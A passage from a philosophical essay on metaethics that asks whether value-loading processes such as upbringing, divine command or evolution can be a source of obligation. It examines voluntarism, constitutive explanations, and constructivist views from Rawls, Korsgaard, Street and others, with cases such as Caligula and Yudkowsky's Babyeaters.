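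A person in Milwaukee is north of Chicago because Milwaukee is north of Chicago, and being north of a place just *is* being somewhere north of it. Schroeder calls explanations of this sort constitutive. A voluntarist can give one by saying that for a person to be obliged to do something just is for God to have commanded her to do it. This explanation requires no prior obligation to obey God. A voluntarist who thinks it matters that God made and saved us can say that obligation consists in the commands of one's creator and saviour.

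Olson, reviewing Schroeder's 2014 book *Explaining the Reasons We Share* under the same title, doubts that the two models compete. It seems a philosopher could explain particular duties by a general one, as the Standard Model requires, and also say what it is to have any duty. For instance, a utilitarian could explain why someone should give up meat by citing her general duty to promote happiness, and add an account of what a duty is. Combining the two explanations wouldn't help a voluntarist who accepted the Standard Model for every obligation, because she would still need a basic duty to obey that no command explained.

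### A process in place of the command

The same theory can be stated with a value-loading process in place of God. Whenever a person ought to do A, that is because the process that gave her her values left her judging that she ought to do A. An upbringing, for example, might leave a woman called Ines judging that she ought to visit her old teacher in hospital. A stage hypnotist could have left her with the same judgement, but few people would think he had given her a duty. If her upbringing did give her one, it must have some authority that the hypnotist lacks.

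On the Standard Model, Ines ought to visit her teacher because her upbringing requires it and she already ought to do what her upbringing requires. The bridge principle, "if the process yields X, then X is right", plays the same role here as the conditional about Rachel's thoughts. It needs an explanation, and the prior duty to heed one's upbringing provides one. Her upbringing can't have created that duty. Her parents may have taught her to abide by whatever they taught her, but this lesson binds her only if their lessons bind her in general. The duty is therefore an independent moral source, and her upbringing only determines what the duty requires of her.

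On the constitutive model, Ines's obligation to visit her teacher consists in her upbringing producing the judgement that she is obliged to. The bridge principle then follows from what obligation is, much as the conditional about Milwaukee follows from what being north of a place is, given where Milwaukee lies. Ines needs no prior duty to heed her upbringing. The theorist still has to explain why we should believe that obligation consists in this, but she would do so by giving evidence for her account rather than by citing another duty.

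A theorist might also say that the process *causes* obligations, as striking a match causes a flame. The philosopher Philip Quinn defended a causal theory like this about God's will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* raises several objections to it. If an obligation is separate from the act of will that causes it, we need an explanation of why the two always occur together. A prior duty to obey would explain this, but the theory rules out such a duty. The causal link would also be unlike anything else in ethics. A promise to help someone move house is at least part of the reason to help, but on the causal theory God's will only creates a reason. If Ines's upbringing also only created a reason, she couldn't cite the upbringing as her reason for going to the hospital.

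Finally, the bridge principle could be true with no further explanation. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher, thought this about the principle that a person who promises to do something has a duty to do it, though other duties may outweigh it. He considered such principles as fundamental as the axioms of geometry. A bridge principle like this requires no prior *obligation*, but it would be an independent moral source because the process didn't make it true.

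### Does the bridge principle itself have a source?

Heathwood (2012) argues in *Could Morality Have a Source?* that anyone who believes in moral truths must accept some that have no source. Suppose God's commands make it true that people should keep their promises. We can then ask what makes it true that God's commands have this effect. According to Heathwood, "if God commands an act, it is thereby obligatory" is a moral claim, like Ross's principle about promises. Both are claims that when some non-moral condition holds, a moral one holds in virtue of it.

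The voluntarist might reply that God makes this principle true by declaring it. The voluntarist would then need a second principle, that God's declaring the first one makes it true. The second principle is also a moral claim, and if God makes it true by declaring it, the voluntarist needs a third. An endless series of principles wouldn't give morality a source, because nothing would make the series as a whole true.

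The same problem arises with upbringing. Ines's parents may have taught her the bridge principle along with everything else, but their teaching makes it true only if the teachings of one's upbringing are true in general. Heathwood thinks that accounts of what obligation consists in also face this problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees with Heathwood about whether accounts of what obligation consists in are moral claims. Someone can define sin as an offence against God and also believe that there is no God and hence no sin. In the same way, a person can accept an account of obligation and think that nobody has any obligations. Heathwood can answer that Ross's principle is surely a moral claim, even though it doesn't oblige anyone until somebody makes a promise.

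Heathwood seems right that the account has moral content, since it implies that Ines ought to visit her teacher if her upbringing yields that judgement. But moral content isn't enough for Cudworth's argument, which requires a prior *obligation*. It does count against the more ambitious view that a process could produce the whole of morality, because even if obligation consists in what the process yields, the process didn't make that true.

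### "Is", "ought" and the open question

In 1740, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. The theory about Ines seems open to this complaint. "Her upbringing yields the judgement that she should go" is a statement about her psychology, and by itself it doesn't imply that she should go.

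Arthur Prior read Cudworth as arguing that "God commands us to do X" implies nothing about what we ought to do unless we add that we ought to do what God commands. Prior was right about the logic, but as Schroeder points out, the inference is valid even if the added premise is read only as a conditional, "if God commands us to do X, we ought to do X". Hume's gap therefore shows that the argument needs a bridge principle, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a prior obligation.

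A logical gap between two statements doesn't always mean that they describe separate facts. "This glass contains H2O" doesn't logically imply "this glass contains water" unless we add that water is H2O. Still, once the H2O is in the glass, nothing more has to happen for the glass to contain water.

G. E. Moore's open-question argument, from his *Principia Ethica* (1903), directly challenges accounts of what moral properties consist in. Suppose someone identifies goodness with a natural property, such as pleasantness. A person can know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore thought she couldn't do this if goodness were pleasantness, because she would be asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Similarly, a man who knows he was raised to avenge insults doesn't seem confused when he asks whether he ought to avenge one.

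Price had made much the same point against voluntarists in the eighteenth century. He argued that if "right" only meant "commanded", then saying that obeying a command is right would only be saying that obeying a command is obeying a command. Schroeder thinks that Cudworth and Price needed this second argument to complete the first. A voluntarist who says that obligation *consists* in God's commands faces the open question, and one who doesn't has to fall back on the Standard Model and its circularity. If Schroeder is right, Cudworth's argument can't refute constitutive accounts by itself, although Korsgaard has used it as if it could.

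### Informative identities

The usual reply to Moore is that a true identity statement can be informative. A chemist could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, because the two terms differ in meaning even though they refer to the same stuff.

Robert Adams later used this reply to defend voluntarism. In 1973, he had claimed that "wrong", as Jews and Christians use the word, means contrary to the commands of a loving God. On that view, believers and atheists would mean different things by "wrong", and would not really disagree when one called an act wrong and the other denied it. By 1979, he held that everyone shares one concept of wrongness, which describes a role, and that the property of being contrary to a loving God's commands fills this role best. Anyone who grasps the concept knows that wrongness is a property of actions, that people generally oppose what they regard as wrong, that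 an act's wrongness is a reason to oppose it, and that certain acts, such as torturing someone for fun, are wrong.

The property of being condemned by one's upbringing fills only part of this role. People generally oppose what they were brought up to condemn, but it is less clear that an upbringing's condemnation is a reason to oppose an act. A man who discovers that he dislikes a neighbour's accent only because his parents mocked it usually takes this as grounds for ignoring the dislike. And torture for fun has the property only where upbringing happens to condemn it. Adams's method answers Moore, but it also requires a proposed identity to fit moral judgements that people already accept.

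The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions Adams's comparison with water. People can use water without knowing any chemistry. But Adams thinks it is part of the meaning of "obligation" that somebody has made a demand, and it is hard to see who except God could make the demands that morality involves. If so, the link with God is part of the word's meaning rather than a later discovery. A process theory is less exposed to this objection and closer to the water case than Adams's theory is, since people talked about obligations long before anyone had heard of natural selection.

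Some identities are also easier to believe than others. Schroeder suggests that Cudworth's argument seems weaker against consequentialism because it is fairly plausible that being obligatory just is bringing about the most good. "Good" and "obligatory" are both normative words, and someone who doubts that commands could amount to obligations may accept that goodness could. A process theorist doesn't have this advantage, because "the process yields it" describes only a cause and its effect.

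### A process that yields cruelty

Suppose a warrior caste brings up its children to believe they ought to torment prisoners. If obligation consists in what one's upbringing yields, these children ought to torment prisoners when they grow up. Returning to the Standard Model doesn't help, because a basic duty to heed one's upbringing has the same result, as does an unexplained bridge principle. The objection is to the principle that upbringing determines obligation, however that principle is explained.

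Some philosophers accept conclusions like this. Chang (2013) discusses an example about agony in *Grounding practical normativity*. Many philosophers think that a person's reasons depend on her desires. Derek Parfit objected that someone with suitable desires would then have most reason to want agony for its own sake. A common reply is that such people are very rare. Chang compares this to a utilitarian who is told that his theory could require punishing an innocent person and answers that the situation seldom arises. She thinks the theory gives the wrong answer even if nobody is ever in that situation. The warrior caste is also a realistic case, since many people have been brought up to be cruel to enemies.

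A better reply is to restrict the theory. Adams identified wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a loving God, who wouldn't command cruelty for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voluntarists who take this line usually claim only that God's will creates *obligations*, and leave other values, such as benevolence, independent of his will. On this view, God has reasons for his commands, so morality isn't arbitrary.

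A process theorist could likewise say that only upbringings by loving parents create obligations. Loving parents can still teach their children to despise outsiders, so she would need to add more conditions. She would also have to explain why love qualifies an upbringing and strict discipline doesn't. If her answer is that love is good, she is relying on an independent standard of goodness, though not on a prior obligation. A theory based on natural selection is harder to repair in this way, because natural selection isn't loving and has no reasons for what it produces.

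### Reasons that the will creates

Chang thinks people can create some, but not all, of their own reasons for action. Such reasons can be much weaker than obligations. She compares creating a reason to naming a baby. If parents name their son Winston, that makes Winston his name. She thinks a person can similarly make something a reason by putting herself behind it, or "willing" it to be one.

The view that the will is the source of every reason faces two familiar objections. First, a Mafioso could give himself a decisive reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps just by willing it. Second, if a rational will must at least be consistent, we can ask what reason a person has to be consistent. If that reason comes from her will, we can ask the same question about that act of will. If it doesn't, the will isn't the only source of reasons. Kantians such as Korsgaard reply that nobody can act without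 being guided by certain requirements, but Chang thinks a person can still ask why she should act.

Chang's solution, which she calls hybrid voluntarism, divides reasons into "given" ones, which we discover, and "will-based" ones, which we create. We can create reasons only where the given reasons have run out, meaning that neither of two options is better and they aren't exactly equal, or that one is better but by no definite amount. In the second case, willing can change how much better that option is, but can't make the other option the better one.

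Suppose you can either donate a bonus to Oxfam or spend it on a faster laptop. If the given reasons favour Oxfam by an indefinite margin, you can will the laptop's speed to be a reason for you, but you should still donate. If the given reasons favour neither, the same act of will may give you most reason to buy the laptop. The Mafioso can give himself *a* reason to shoot, but the given reasons against it remain decisive.

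This also answers the question of why you should exercise your will at all. You might have a given reason to take charge of your life instead of tossing a coin. But Chang thinks nothing guides your choice to will the laptop's speed, rather than Oxfam's good work, to be a reason. Asking for a reason would be like asking a startled person what reason she had to flinch instead of laughing.

Chang doesn't claim to have proved any of this, and she concedes that if all reasons had exact weights, her view would never apply. A version of Heathwood's question also applies to her view, since nobody willed it to be true that willing can create reasons. This would be a serious problem if she traced every reason to the will, but she thinks some reasons have other sources.

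Upbringing could play a limited part in this picture. It wouldn't create reasons directly, because on Chang's view a person has to put herself behind a consideration, though she needn't do so consciously. Chang imagines Jane, who thinks of herself as an artist but has committed herself to financial security. An upbringing could lead to such a commitment without Jane noticing. If the given reasons favour neither painting nor banking, she may then have most reason to become a banker, while someone with a different upbringing has most reason to paint. The warriors' upbringing can't give them most reason to be cruel if there are decisive given reasons against tormenting prisoners. Chang prefers to base given reasons on normative facts that don't depend on anyone's desires, so on her view an independent source rules out cruelty.

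## Constructivism: moral facts as the results of a procedure

Chang can rule out cruelty because she accepts some reasons that nobody created. Constructivists want to do without such reasons. They think that once a moral claim follows from the right procedure or standpoint, there is no further fact for it to match. If so, people might start with the values that evolution and upbringing gave them and reach moral facts without an independent moral source, though not every way of reaching a result makes it right.

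### Cakes, trials and bets

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three ways in which a procedure can lead to a just result. Suppose several people want to divide a cake equally. They can ask one of them to cut it and take the last piece. If she wants as much as she can get, she will cut equal pieces, because otherwise the others will leave her the smallest. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because people know what a fair division is before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce it.

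Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, and whether he committed it doesn't depend on the trial. Good rules of evidence make a correct verdict more likely, but no rules can guarantee one. A jury may convict an innocent man even though everyone in court did their job properly.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for the result apart from the procedure. Rawls's example is gambling. Suppose three friends bring £20 each and bet on the tosses of a fair coin until midnight, when one has £45, another has £15 and the third has nothing. Nobody could have said beforehand that this was the right way to divide £60. The division is fair, or at least not unfair, because it resulted from fair bets that they all made freely. The same division would be unfair if one of them had used a weighted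 coin, or if the first friend had simply taken the money and pointed out that fair bets could have had the same result. Rawls insists that people must actually have followed the procedure, since almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets.

A realist who trusts a value-loading process will think of it as something like a trial, although nobody designed natural selection to find the truth. Someone who hopes that the process can produce moral facts needs it to be more like the bets, so that the resulting values are right because the process produced them. The outcome of the bets is fair only because the players agreed to them, nobody cheated and nobody could expect to gain at the others' expense. Natural selection is a poor match, because no one agreed to it and it has no rules against cheating. In the cake game, the population that ends up half modest and half greedy follows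 the replicator equation as exactly as the one in which everybody demands half.

Upbringing is closer to a procedure, because parents can do it well or badly. But most people judge an upbringing partly by the values it instils, much as they judge a trial's rules of evidence by whether those rules help convict the guilty.

### Processes and procedures

A procedure differs from a causal process in that people can carry it out correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a waiter adds up a bill of £14, £9 and £8, carries a three instead of a two, and writes £41. His brain still did what the causes acting on it made it do. A neurologist could describe every step of that process without finding a mistake, unless she also knew how to add.

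Constructivists can therefore reject many stable outcomes. T. M. Scanlon is a constructivist about right and wrong but not about reasons in general. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. A modest player in the mixed cake population could reasonably reject a custom that gives her greedy neighbour twice as much just because he asked for it, so the custom fails Scanlon's test however long it lasts.

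Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism should be defined in terms of procedures. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, calls that usual definition inadequate and instead defines constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of anyone who takes some things to be good, bad or required. Southwood (2018), in *Constructivism about reasons*, rejects both definitions and makes standards of correct reasoning central. His proposal fits the waiter example well, since the waiter failed to meet a standard of reasoning. On any of these definitions, though, the result of a process isn't a moral fact merely because the process produced it.

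Constructivists usually talk about what people *would* accept. They can appeal to a procedure that nobody has carried out, provided that it has only one correct result. Addition is such a procedure, since a bill has the same total whether or not anyone adds it up. Rawls required someone to actually follow the procedure because fair bets can end in many ways. Korsgaard thinks moral reasoning leads everyone to the same principles. Street needs a definite result for only one person at a time, given that person's values.

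### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard thinks realists can't answer a person who asks why she should be moral. Even if there is a fact that deception is wrong, the person can still ask how this fact could have any authority over someone deciding whether to lie. A further fact that people ought to avoid wrongdoing would raise the same question, as Cudworth saw with the duty to obey commands. Korsgaard therefore looks for requirements that people are already committed to whenever they think about what to do.

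Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on what Korsgaard calls practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Camille, who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. Being an artist gives her obligations to her pupils, but only if she endorses this role on reflection. From here Korsgaard argues roughly as follows:

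1. Camille values painting and treats this as a reason to paint.
2. Painting doesn't have its value independently of anyone who values it. It is worth doing because she chooses it on reflection.
3. By treating her choice as enough to make painting worthwhile, she treats her capacity to make such choices as valuable. Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity".
4. Other people have the same capacity, so it would be incoherent for her to value it in herself and not in them.
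5. So anyone who values anything must value humanity in everyone, which rules out cruelty.

Philosophers call this a transcendental argument because it starts from something people do and works back to what makes that possible. If the argument succeeds, evolution and upbringing could have given Camille almost any interests, and she would still be committed to respecting other people.

The third step is open to doubt, because something can be a condition of a thing's value without being valuable itself. A vaccine is valuable only because there is a disease, but that doesn't make the disease valuable. Korsgaard replies that she is identifying principles constitutive of rational activity, not tracing value back from one thing to another. Constitutive principles come with being a certain kind of thing or activity. A house is meant to provide shelter, so a leaking roof is a defect even without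 a separate rule that houses ought to keep out the rain. Korsgaard thinks that being an agent likewise comes with a standard, which is to govern oneself by universal principles.

The fourth step seems weaker still. Camille could agree that all people must value their *own* capacity to choose. That principle is universal, since it applies to Auguste as much as to her, but it doesn't require her to care about Auguste's capacity. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that each person's humanity gives everyone reasons. Several critics think Korsgaard tacitly assumes the value of humanity as a realist would understand it, which would make respect for other people a premise of her argument.

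It is also unclear how anyone could break a rule that is constitutive of acting. A Mafioso who shoots a rival in the kneecaps seems to be an effective agent. Korsgaard answers that to act at all, he must be trying to follow the principles of practical reason, and that he follows them badly, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. But people agree about what houses are for, while the Mafioso would deny that he was ever trying to act on principles that everyone could share. Even most Kantians deny that moral duties can be worked out from rationality alone.

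### Reasons from a person's own values

Street agrees with Korsgaard that some standards come with the activity of valuing, but she thinks these standards are much thinner than Korsgaard claims and have no moral content. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her 2008 definition, on which something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

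*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains this scrutiny with an example adapted from Street. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but she doesn't realise she can only do so by plane. She still has a reason to take the plane. On Street's account, anyone who judges that she must achieve an end also judges, at least implicitly, that she has a reason to take the necessary means, whatever they turn out to be. If the woman were fully aware that she needed the plane and still insisted that she had no reason to take it, she wouldn't genuinely be judging that she must get to Rome.

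When two of a person's judgements conflict, the more deeply held one determines what she has most reason to do. For example, someone might think that she should eat a bowl of chili and also that she should lead a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgement about living a long life supports many of her other values and draws support from them, whereas little depends on her judgement about the chili, so she has most reason not to eat it.

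This lets Street say more about the warrior caste than a theory on which people's duties are whatever they were raised to believe they are. Suppose the warriors believe that they ought to torment prisoners, but also despise anyone who attacks someone who can't fight back. If their contempt for such attacks is deeper than their belief about prisoners, they have a reason to stop, even if none of them has noticed the conflict. They got both values from their upbringing, but it doesn't settle how those values fit together.

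However, scrutiny doesn't always give an answer. Suppose a diner judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup, knowing that she can't have both. She holds neither judgement more deeply. On Street's account, the two judgements are too incoherent to count as genuine, so neither gives her a reason. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that this is implausible, since both dishes are pleasant and filling and she surely has some reason to eat either.

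Street might reply that the diner also thinks she ought to have lunch, and that the soup would be one way of having it. But soup isn't a *necessary* means to lunch, so Street would need a broader principle, on which people have a reason to take any means sufficient for their ends. A hungry person would then have a reason to kill himself, because that would end his hunger too. Some philosophers accept that he has such a reason and say it is extremely weak. Street can't easily agree, because the hungry person may sincerely and deeply believe that he has no reason at all to kill himself.

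### Why the match stops being a coincidence

Street's dilemma concerns how evolution's influence on our values relates to evaluative truths that don't depend on those values. She holds that there are no such truths, so she explains the match between our values and the evaluative truths differently. On her view, selection and other causes gave people their attitudes, and evaluative truth is a function of those attitudes. For example, breaking a bone is bad, and evolutionary theory would lead us to expect people to think so. According to Street, selection led us to this judgement, and breaking a bone is bad because the judgement survives scrutiny from the rest of our values.

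An election works in a similar way. Suppose a campaign persuades most of a town to vote for a candidate, and she becomes mayor. It is unsurprising that the candidate the campaign made popular also won, because the campaign influenced the votes and the votes determined the winner. People can still be wrong about who won, for instance if an official miscounts, just as Street allows that people can be wrong about their reasons.

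Street leaves the causal story to scientists and can accept whatever they discover. She also thinks her argument against realism doesn't depend on Darwin and would work with any cause of our values that meets two conditions. The cause must have influenced our values so heavily that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and scientists must be able to explain its influence better without supposing that it tracked the truth. Upbringing might well meet both conditions.

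On this view, nothing was valuable before there was life. Creatures then began to value things because those that did tended to survive, so in Street's words, "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". She adds that people with complicated values can now come to value something because they recognise that it is valuable. A man who cares about honesty may realise that he has been unfair to a blunt colleague and start to appreciate her. He has learned something about value, even though the standards he used came from his own attitudes.

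Street's explanation works only if attitudes settle evaluative truth. We know from electoral law that votes decide who becomes mayor, not from a campaign's effect on the votes. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that even if evolution has profoundly influenced our normative judgements, this mostly tells us nothing about what ultimately grounds normativity. Street's best answer is that she offers her view as a metaethical hypothesis rather than deducing it from evolution, and counts in its favour that it explains a match that realists leave unexplained.

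### Does Street's argument apply to her own view?

A realist may suspect that Street's view doesn't escape the argument she used against realism. The election suggests one way to develop this objection, because votes don't determine a winner until there is a rule for counting them. Suppose nine people rank three candidates:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
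| 4 | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| 3 | Cedar | Birch | Ash |
| 2 | Birch | Cedar | Ash |

With the same voter preferences, Ash wins if the rule picks the candidate with the most first choices, but Birch wins if it picks whoever would beat each rival head to head. Birch beats Ash by five votes to four and Cedar by six to three.

A view that derives reasons from attitudes also needs a rule for deriving them. A person's reasons might depend on her strongest present desires, on what would survive scrutiny from all of her values, or on what her whole community would agree to. Street prefers the second rule. If that rule is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, she seems to have accepted an independent truth about reasons, and a realist could ask how creatures with our evolutionary history managed to find it. If it is correct only because of our attitudes, we need another rule to determine which rule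 our attitudes support.

Street can reply that the rule comes from what judging is. The woman who must get to Rome doesn't need an independent truth about means and ends, because she wouldn't be making a judgement if she rejected the means. This is a good reply about consistency, but it doesn't show that being right consists only in coherence with a person's other judgements. A realist could accept everything Street says about the trip to Rome.

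In a note to her 2006 paper, Street says she thinks her argument can be extended to reasons for belief. If so, whether people have reason to accept her theory depends on their standards of evidence. This is not as self-defeating as it sounds, because she is addressing readers who already trust scientific explanations, and on her view they have reason to listen. She would have to admit that someone with perfectly coherent but very different standards might have no reason to agree with her.

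### Are the starting conditions already moral?

Russ Shafer-Landau poses a dilemma for every kind of constructivism. Imagine two meetings about how to divide a cake. In one, everyone is well informed and anyone can veto a proposal. In the other, the strongest person makes an offer and the rest must take it or go without. The first will probably agree on equal shares, and the second probably won't. A constructivist who trusts the first meeting because it treats people as equals has made a moral assumption before it starts, so equality is an independent moral source. But if she chooses a meeting without using any moral standard, nothing ensures that its decisions will resemble morality.

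Rawls's bets don't avoid the dilemma, because they lead to a fair result only if the conditions are fair to begin with. He knew of a related worry about Kant, who seems to know what his procedure will yield before using it. Rawls's answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that constructivism describes what the soundest moral doctrine would look like once people had reflected on it properly. That is a respectable aim, but such a description doesn't explain how morality could come from something that isn't moral.

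Scanlon accepts that his procedure has inputs that no procedure produced. He thinks people must rely on truths about reasons to decide which principles it would be reasonable to reject, and that trying to construct those truths as well would presuppose what it was meant to explain. His theory avoids the dilemma by limiting what it constructs. A value-loading process might then affect which principles people could reasonably reject, by changing what they need or suffer from, but the truths about reasons would be independent of it.

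Korsgaard denies that she has to choose. She starts from what any agent must do in order to act, which isn't a moral assumption, and argues that respect for humanity follows from it. This would fully answer Shafer-Landau if her argument worked, but it looks weakest in the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, starts from the fact that people depend on one another and that neither instinct nor providence coordinates what they do. They have to reason together, so they can only offer one another principles that everyone could follow. No group can coherently adopt a principle that would destroy or undermine the agency of some of its members, and O'Neill concludes that coercion and deception are wrong. She admits that her defence of reason is circular, but any defence of the most basic standards of reasoning would have to use those standards.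 Her argument is persuasive about people who need to reason with each other, but a tyrant with a loyal army may not need to reason with his prisoners and could refuse to count them as part of the group.

Street accepts the other side of the dilemma. Her standards of scrutiny have no moral content, so she can't promise that everyone's values will lead to morality.

Constructivists can fairly point out that realists have to stop explaining somewhere too. Shafer-Landau, a realist, says that certain facts simply are reasons and that "there won't be any illuminating explanation" of why. But Korsgaard claimed to explain the authority of morality where realists could only assert it. If she also has to stop at an unexplained standard, she loses much of that advantage.

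### Why be an agent?

Enoch raised another objection in 2006. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without governing herself by certain principles. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who lacks whatever makes someone an agent but is otherwise as much like one as possible. The shmagent doesn't mind that his movements don't count as actions. Similarly, someone who moves his bishop like a knight isn't playing chess, but this gives him no reason to stop unless he has a reason to play chess. Enoch concludes that the rules of agency can give us reasons only if we already have a reason to be agents, which those rules can't supply.

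The usual reply is that chess is optional but agency isn't. A player can quit a game of chess, but quitting is itself an action. Even asking whether there is a reason to be an agent requires deliberating, which only agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to escape an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. He has a point. A prisoner forced to play chess all day couldn't escape the game, but he might still have no reason to care about winning.

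*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides of the shmagency objection have misunderstood where the authority of agency comes from, and that the objection is weaker than most people think. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* rejects the demand for a prior reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even without one. Similarly, a man may have had no reason to become a father, but once he has a daughter he has plenty of reasons to look after her.

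This seems right. An agent may not need a prior reason before she can have any, just as Marcus didn't have to be north of anything before he could be north of Chicago. But the comparison with parenthood only shows that this is possible. Most people believe that fathers have reasons to look after their children, so nobody needs to derive those reasons from the definition of a father. Korsgaard does have to derive respect for humanity from agency, and Enoch's critics don't supply that derivation. Street has less difficulty here, because the only standards she derives from valuing are so minimal that it is hard to imagine making a judgement without them.

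### Caligula

Because its standards are thin, Street's view implies that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who aims only to maximise other people's suffering, has reason to torture people for fun. Allan Gibbard raised a similar case in 1999 in reply to Korsgaard, and critics often say that constructivism gives people like this too many reasons. It may also give other people too few. On Street's view, a man who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything has no reason to do it if none of his values supports it.

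On Street's view, a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, so Caligula's victims and nearly everyone else still have excellent reasons to stop him. They can also truthfully call him cruel. Street doesn't have to say that any actual tyrant is in his position, either. A real emperor would almost certainly have cared about other things, such as loyalty or his own children, and some of these might have counted against torture when he thought them through. But she can't say that the perfectly coherent Caligula is mistaken about what he has reason to do.

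This will worry some readers, since it suggests that they oppose torture only because of how they happened to turn out. Street compares moral commitments to love. A mother might never have met her son's father, but that is no reason for her to love her son less. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that the comparison confuses love's power to move people with its authority. An alcoholic's craving is also powerful, but it doesn't follow that he ought to drink. Street can reply that the craving conflicts with his other values, while a mother's love usually doesn't conflict with hers. That distinguishes the two cases, but Caligula's pleasure in torture doesn't conflict with his other values either.

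Other constructivists have tried to keep Street's starting point and still reject torture. James Lenman thinks that people work out moral standards by deliberating together over time in a community that treats its members as free and equal, and that such deliberation could never approve torture for fun. On this view, Caligula represents a political collapse, and his private reasoning need not be faulty. This gives the rest of us a shared standard by which to condemn him, but it doesn't give him a reason to join the discussion. Shafer-Landau would also call a community of free equals a moral starting condition.

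Anyone who is certain that Caligula is mistaken, by a standard that doesn't depend on his values, has a reason to prefer realism to Street's view, which doesn't allow for such a standard. But realists then have to explain how evolution and upbringing gave them the right values and Caligula the wrong ones. Korsgaard would avoid both problems if she could show that Caligula's values are incoherent, which is why so much of the debate has been about her argument.

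In later work from 2016, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street suggests a stronger view, that ethics could be objective if every agent faces the same problem and morality is the best or only solution to it. She takes this problem to be loss, since anyone attached to something can lose it. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that people can meet this problem by identifying with pure awareness, a point of view that belongs to no one in particular and so has nothing to lose. She thinks someone who takes this point of view will arrive at an ethics of compassion.

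Caligula faces the problem, since his victims die and his power won't last. But he might respond by caring less about everything, which wouldn't make him compassionate. The proposal also requires people to see their lives from such a distance that they may no longer recognise them as their own. *Objectivity and Idolatry* criticises this attempt and then questions the search for a proof that morality is objective. It argues that wishful thinking may explain people's belief in objective morality at least as well as the truth of that belief does.

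## If a different process had produced different values

Caligula is one man whose values differ from everybody else's, but evolution could have given the whole species different values. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs of the males they have driven out. Street asks her readers to imagine that humans had evolved along similar lines. Men would often feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and women wouldn't hold it against them and would soon welcome their advances. She expects that people's considered judgements would have changed to match. They would probably have *thought* infanticide right, which leaves open whether it would have *been* right.

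Charles Darwin raised a similar possibility in *The Descent of Man* (1871). As Mogensen recounts, he wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Reviewers were appalled. One warned that society would collapse if the doctrine became popular, and Frances Cobbe complained that it reduced conscience to a "provincial prejudice".

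The test question needs one restriction, because changing a species' nature also changes what hurts its members, which can affect what is right on almost any moral theory. Street also imagines humans who had evolved like bonobos and felt that all sorts of occasions called for sex with all sorts of partners. If nobody in such a society felt jealous or betrayed, a realist could agree that its customs were fine, by the same principles that apply to us. Her third example is humans who, like social insects, are devoted to the community and see their own survival as good only if it is useful to others. It is less clear what a realist should say about them, because an early death might not be the same loss to such a person. The lion case therefore needs the assumption that the infants can suffer as much as ours and have as much to lose.

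### The Babyeaters

Unlike lions, Yudkowsky's fictional Babyeaters can reflect on what they do. They appear in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (2009), the first chapter of his novella *Three Worlds Collide*, which he wrote partly to illustrate some points about metaethics.

The Babyeaters' ancestors had hundreds of young at a time. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in a shared pen but couldn't grow enough food for all of them. The more children a parent put in the pen, the more were likely to survive, so no parent gained by having fewer. But the tribe as a whole did better if the adults ate most of the young and looked after the rest properly. Tribes therefore treated anyone who hid a child, or was lenient with their own, as a traitor. The emotions behind this punishment later became the basis of Babyeater honour and friendship. Their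 word for "good" literally means eating children, and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy".

The victims are old enough to talk, and they protest as the adults eat them. The parents love them and consider it noble to overcome that love. The Babyeaters later acquired the technology to limit themselves to one birth, which would have made the killing unnecessary, but they decided to keep the practice.

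Street's constructivist would look for a conflict between the parents' love and the killing. The Babyeaters have already noticed this conflict and built their idea of virtue around it. When one of the human crew wonders whether they could convince the aliens that they are wrong, a colleague doubts it. The Babyeaters have also considered what other species might value. In some of their science fiction, wise aliens say that no species could become intelligent and cooperative without eating its young.

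A story about lion-like humans makes it harder to assume that intelligence, science and long reflection would have led them to agree with us about infanticide. It can't show that such a species is likely, or even biologically possible.

### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's theory of ethics implies that infanticide would have been wrong even if humans had evolved like lions. *The Meaning of Right* (2008), which presents the theory, starts with how people use the word "right". If it is right to save a child from a train, it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, and right to pull the string that flips the switch. A simple planning machine could work the same way. It would tag every situation that leads to the child's survival, trace the tags back to something it could do, and do it. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child's survival".

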